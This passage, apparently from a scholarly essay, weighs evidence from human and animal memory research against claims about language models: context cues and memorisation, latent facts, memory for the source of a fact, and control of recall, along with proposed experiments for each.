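Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, take a similar line in a survey of memory systems published in October. They use terms from psychology as a vocabulary for design and list where each term could mislead:

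| Term | What designers can take from it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Store events with their time, source and participants | Software made these records, and nobody is recollecting anything |
| Semantic memory | Condense repeated observations into general facts | Condensing can erase sources, doubts and conflicting versions |
| Working memory | Keep track of the current task | A long prompt is not a lasting memory |
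| Procedural memory | Save methods that worked | A saved method may be a fragile shortcut or an unsafe habit |
| Consolidation and forgetting | Decide what to keep, compress or delete | These are policy choices, with no direct link to sleep or biology |
| Context binding and learning from surprise | Record where a fact came from and when new evidence conflicts with it | The comparison can hide the need for checks, logs and a way to undo changes |

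Some of these warnings would apply without any analogy. For example, a saved shortcut can be unsafe even if nobody calls it procedural memory. The benefits also depend less on neuroscience than the terms suggest. Han and colleagues cite Bausch and colleagues' recordings of single neurons, among other studies, as a reason to store the time and source of each memory, but database designers stored such details long before anyone found those neurons.

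The human evidence therefore has to be judged claim by claim. Four claims about language models come up often, and research on people supports some of them much more than others.

### Does a prompt that resembles the training text improve recall?

Context affects recall in language models, and tests on the models show this more convincingly than any comparison with people. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 50,000 random passages from a collection of web text. The researchers gave each model the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a passage and measured the probability it assigned to the next 32. Longer openings raised this probability in all three models.

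They also placed another document before the opening, either the most or the least related one from a set of about 68,000. This mainly affected borderline passages, pushing more of them below the threshold for counting as memorised than above it. Many passages stayed above the threshold whichever document came first. The extra document made less difference when the opening was longer.

The pattern looks like outshining, in which a strong cue reduces the effect of the surrounding context. But a longer opening makes almost any text easier to predict, including text a model has never seen. The threshold was also low enough that some predictable passages could pass without the model having memorized them. A passage passed if its 32 tokens had an average probability of about 61% each, at which rate the model would produce the whole passage about once in nine million attempts.

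Comparing texts from inside and outside the training data helps to separate memory from prediction. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) cites such a test by Cooper and colleagues on OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights. The model reproduced 10-token endings from texts outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it, but almost never reproduced 50-token endings from outside. Long matches are therefore good evidence of memory. Prompts closer to the kind of text a model had trained on led to more copying, including when only long matches were counted.

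Models also copied long stretches without a prompt. The researchers inspected 100 such outputs from OLMo 3, and 72 were coding exercises or code. A model may need almost no cue to recall text that appears often enough in training.

Nairne argues from research on people that a cue has to single out its target. Researchers could test this in a model by training it on invented passages, some with unique openings and some with openings that many other passages share. They could then lengthen the prompt by the same amount for both groups. If the same is true of models, the extra words should help much less when they also fit all the competing passages.

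### Can a model still hold a fact that it fails to give?

The human evidence has been more useful here. It gave researchers the distinction between available and accessible information, and a way to tell them apart by changing the cue while leaving the memory alone. Gershman and colleagues describe similar results in animals. Animals given drugs that block protein production after learning usually show no sign of the memory, but it sometimes reappears on a later test. An animal that has stopped fearing a signal once paired with a shock may also fear it again after a single reminder of the shock.

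Tests on models, unlike these findings about the brain, can show that a particular model holds a particular fact. They have already found many facts that a model can give only with the right cue. The main remaining doubt is whether the model recalls these facts or guesses them from cues that give too much away.

Researchers could test whether a model still stores facts it can no longer recall by training two copies in the same way, except that only one sees a set of invented facts. They would then train both on other material until neither could answer questions about those facts, and give both the same cues. If only the copy that saw the facts recovered them, it must have kept them. Failing to recover a fact wouldn't prove that it was gone, because a better cue might still bring it out.

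### Does a model remember reading a particular document?

Human memory research mostly counts against the claim that a network remembers encountering any document it can reproduce word for word, because people can recall words without remembering when they encountered them. Many people can recite a nursery rhyme with no memory of learning it, and patients with frontal damage may remember a fact but forget where it came from.

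Salehjahromi and colleagues deny that language models have lived episodic memory. They add that a model can complete a pattern using statistical associations from its training, without retrieving any personal episode.

The strongest argument on the other side is Irie's proof, which implies that a linear layer's output includes a separate contribution from every training step. In that sense, a trace of each document survives, but the weights store only the sum of these contributions.

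A model could still have something narrower, like a person's memory for the source of a fact. To test for this, researchers could train two copies of a model on documents that pair invented facts with arbitrary details, such as an author's name or an unrelated remark in the next paragraph. The pairings would differ between the copies. Researchers would then test whether each copy could identify which details went with which fact, and which of two documents it had trained on first. Success on both tests would be evidence that the weights keep some record of separate encounters, but not that the model experienced reading the documents or can relive it.

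A model with an external store is different because the store can hold a dated copy of the document. The model then reads that copy, much as someone might read an old diary to learn about a day they have forgotten.

### Does a model direct and check its recall?

Models sometimes recover a fact by writing out related ones, but this only loosely resembles what the prefrontal cortex does. The brain evidence is useful here because it distinguishes parts of recall that are easy to confuse. For example, a person can retrieve a memory other than the one they wanted and fail to notice the mistake. Salehjahromi and colleagues say that separating retrieval from choosing a response, feeling confident and reporting the answer is an open problem for both fields.

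Researchers could adapt the experiment with rats and two dishes to test whether a model directs its recall. They could train a model on two invented directories that list different cities for the same people, then ask for a person's city in one directory or the other. They would look for parts of the model whose removal left it able to complete entries from either directory but unable to choose the right city when asked. As a control, they would remove other parts of the same size to check whether any such removal made the model worse at choosing.

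Confabulation in patients suggests a way to test whether a model checks its answers. If some part of the model rejects bad answers, disabling that part should make the model give more confident wrong answers without reducing how often the right answer appears among its attempts. A general loss of ability would also make the right answer appear less often.

Passing both tests would show only that a model does some of the same jobs as the prefrontal cortex. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) considers whether one could close this gap by defining a brain area so broadly that artificial networks could have one. It objects that this stretches the idea of a brain area too far, and that the problem would recur because the "prefrontal cortex" would then be made of neurons in brains and software in networks.
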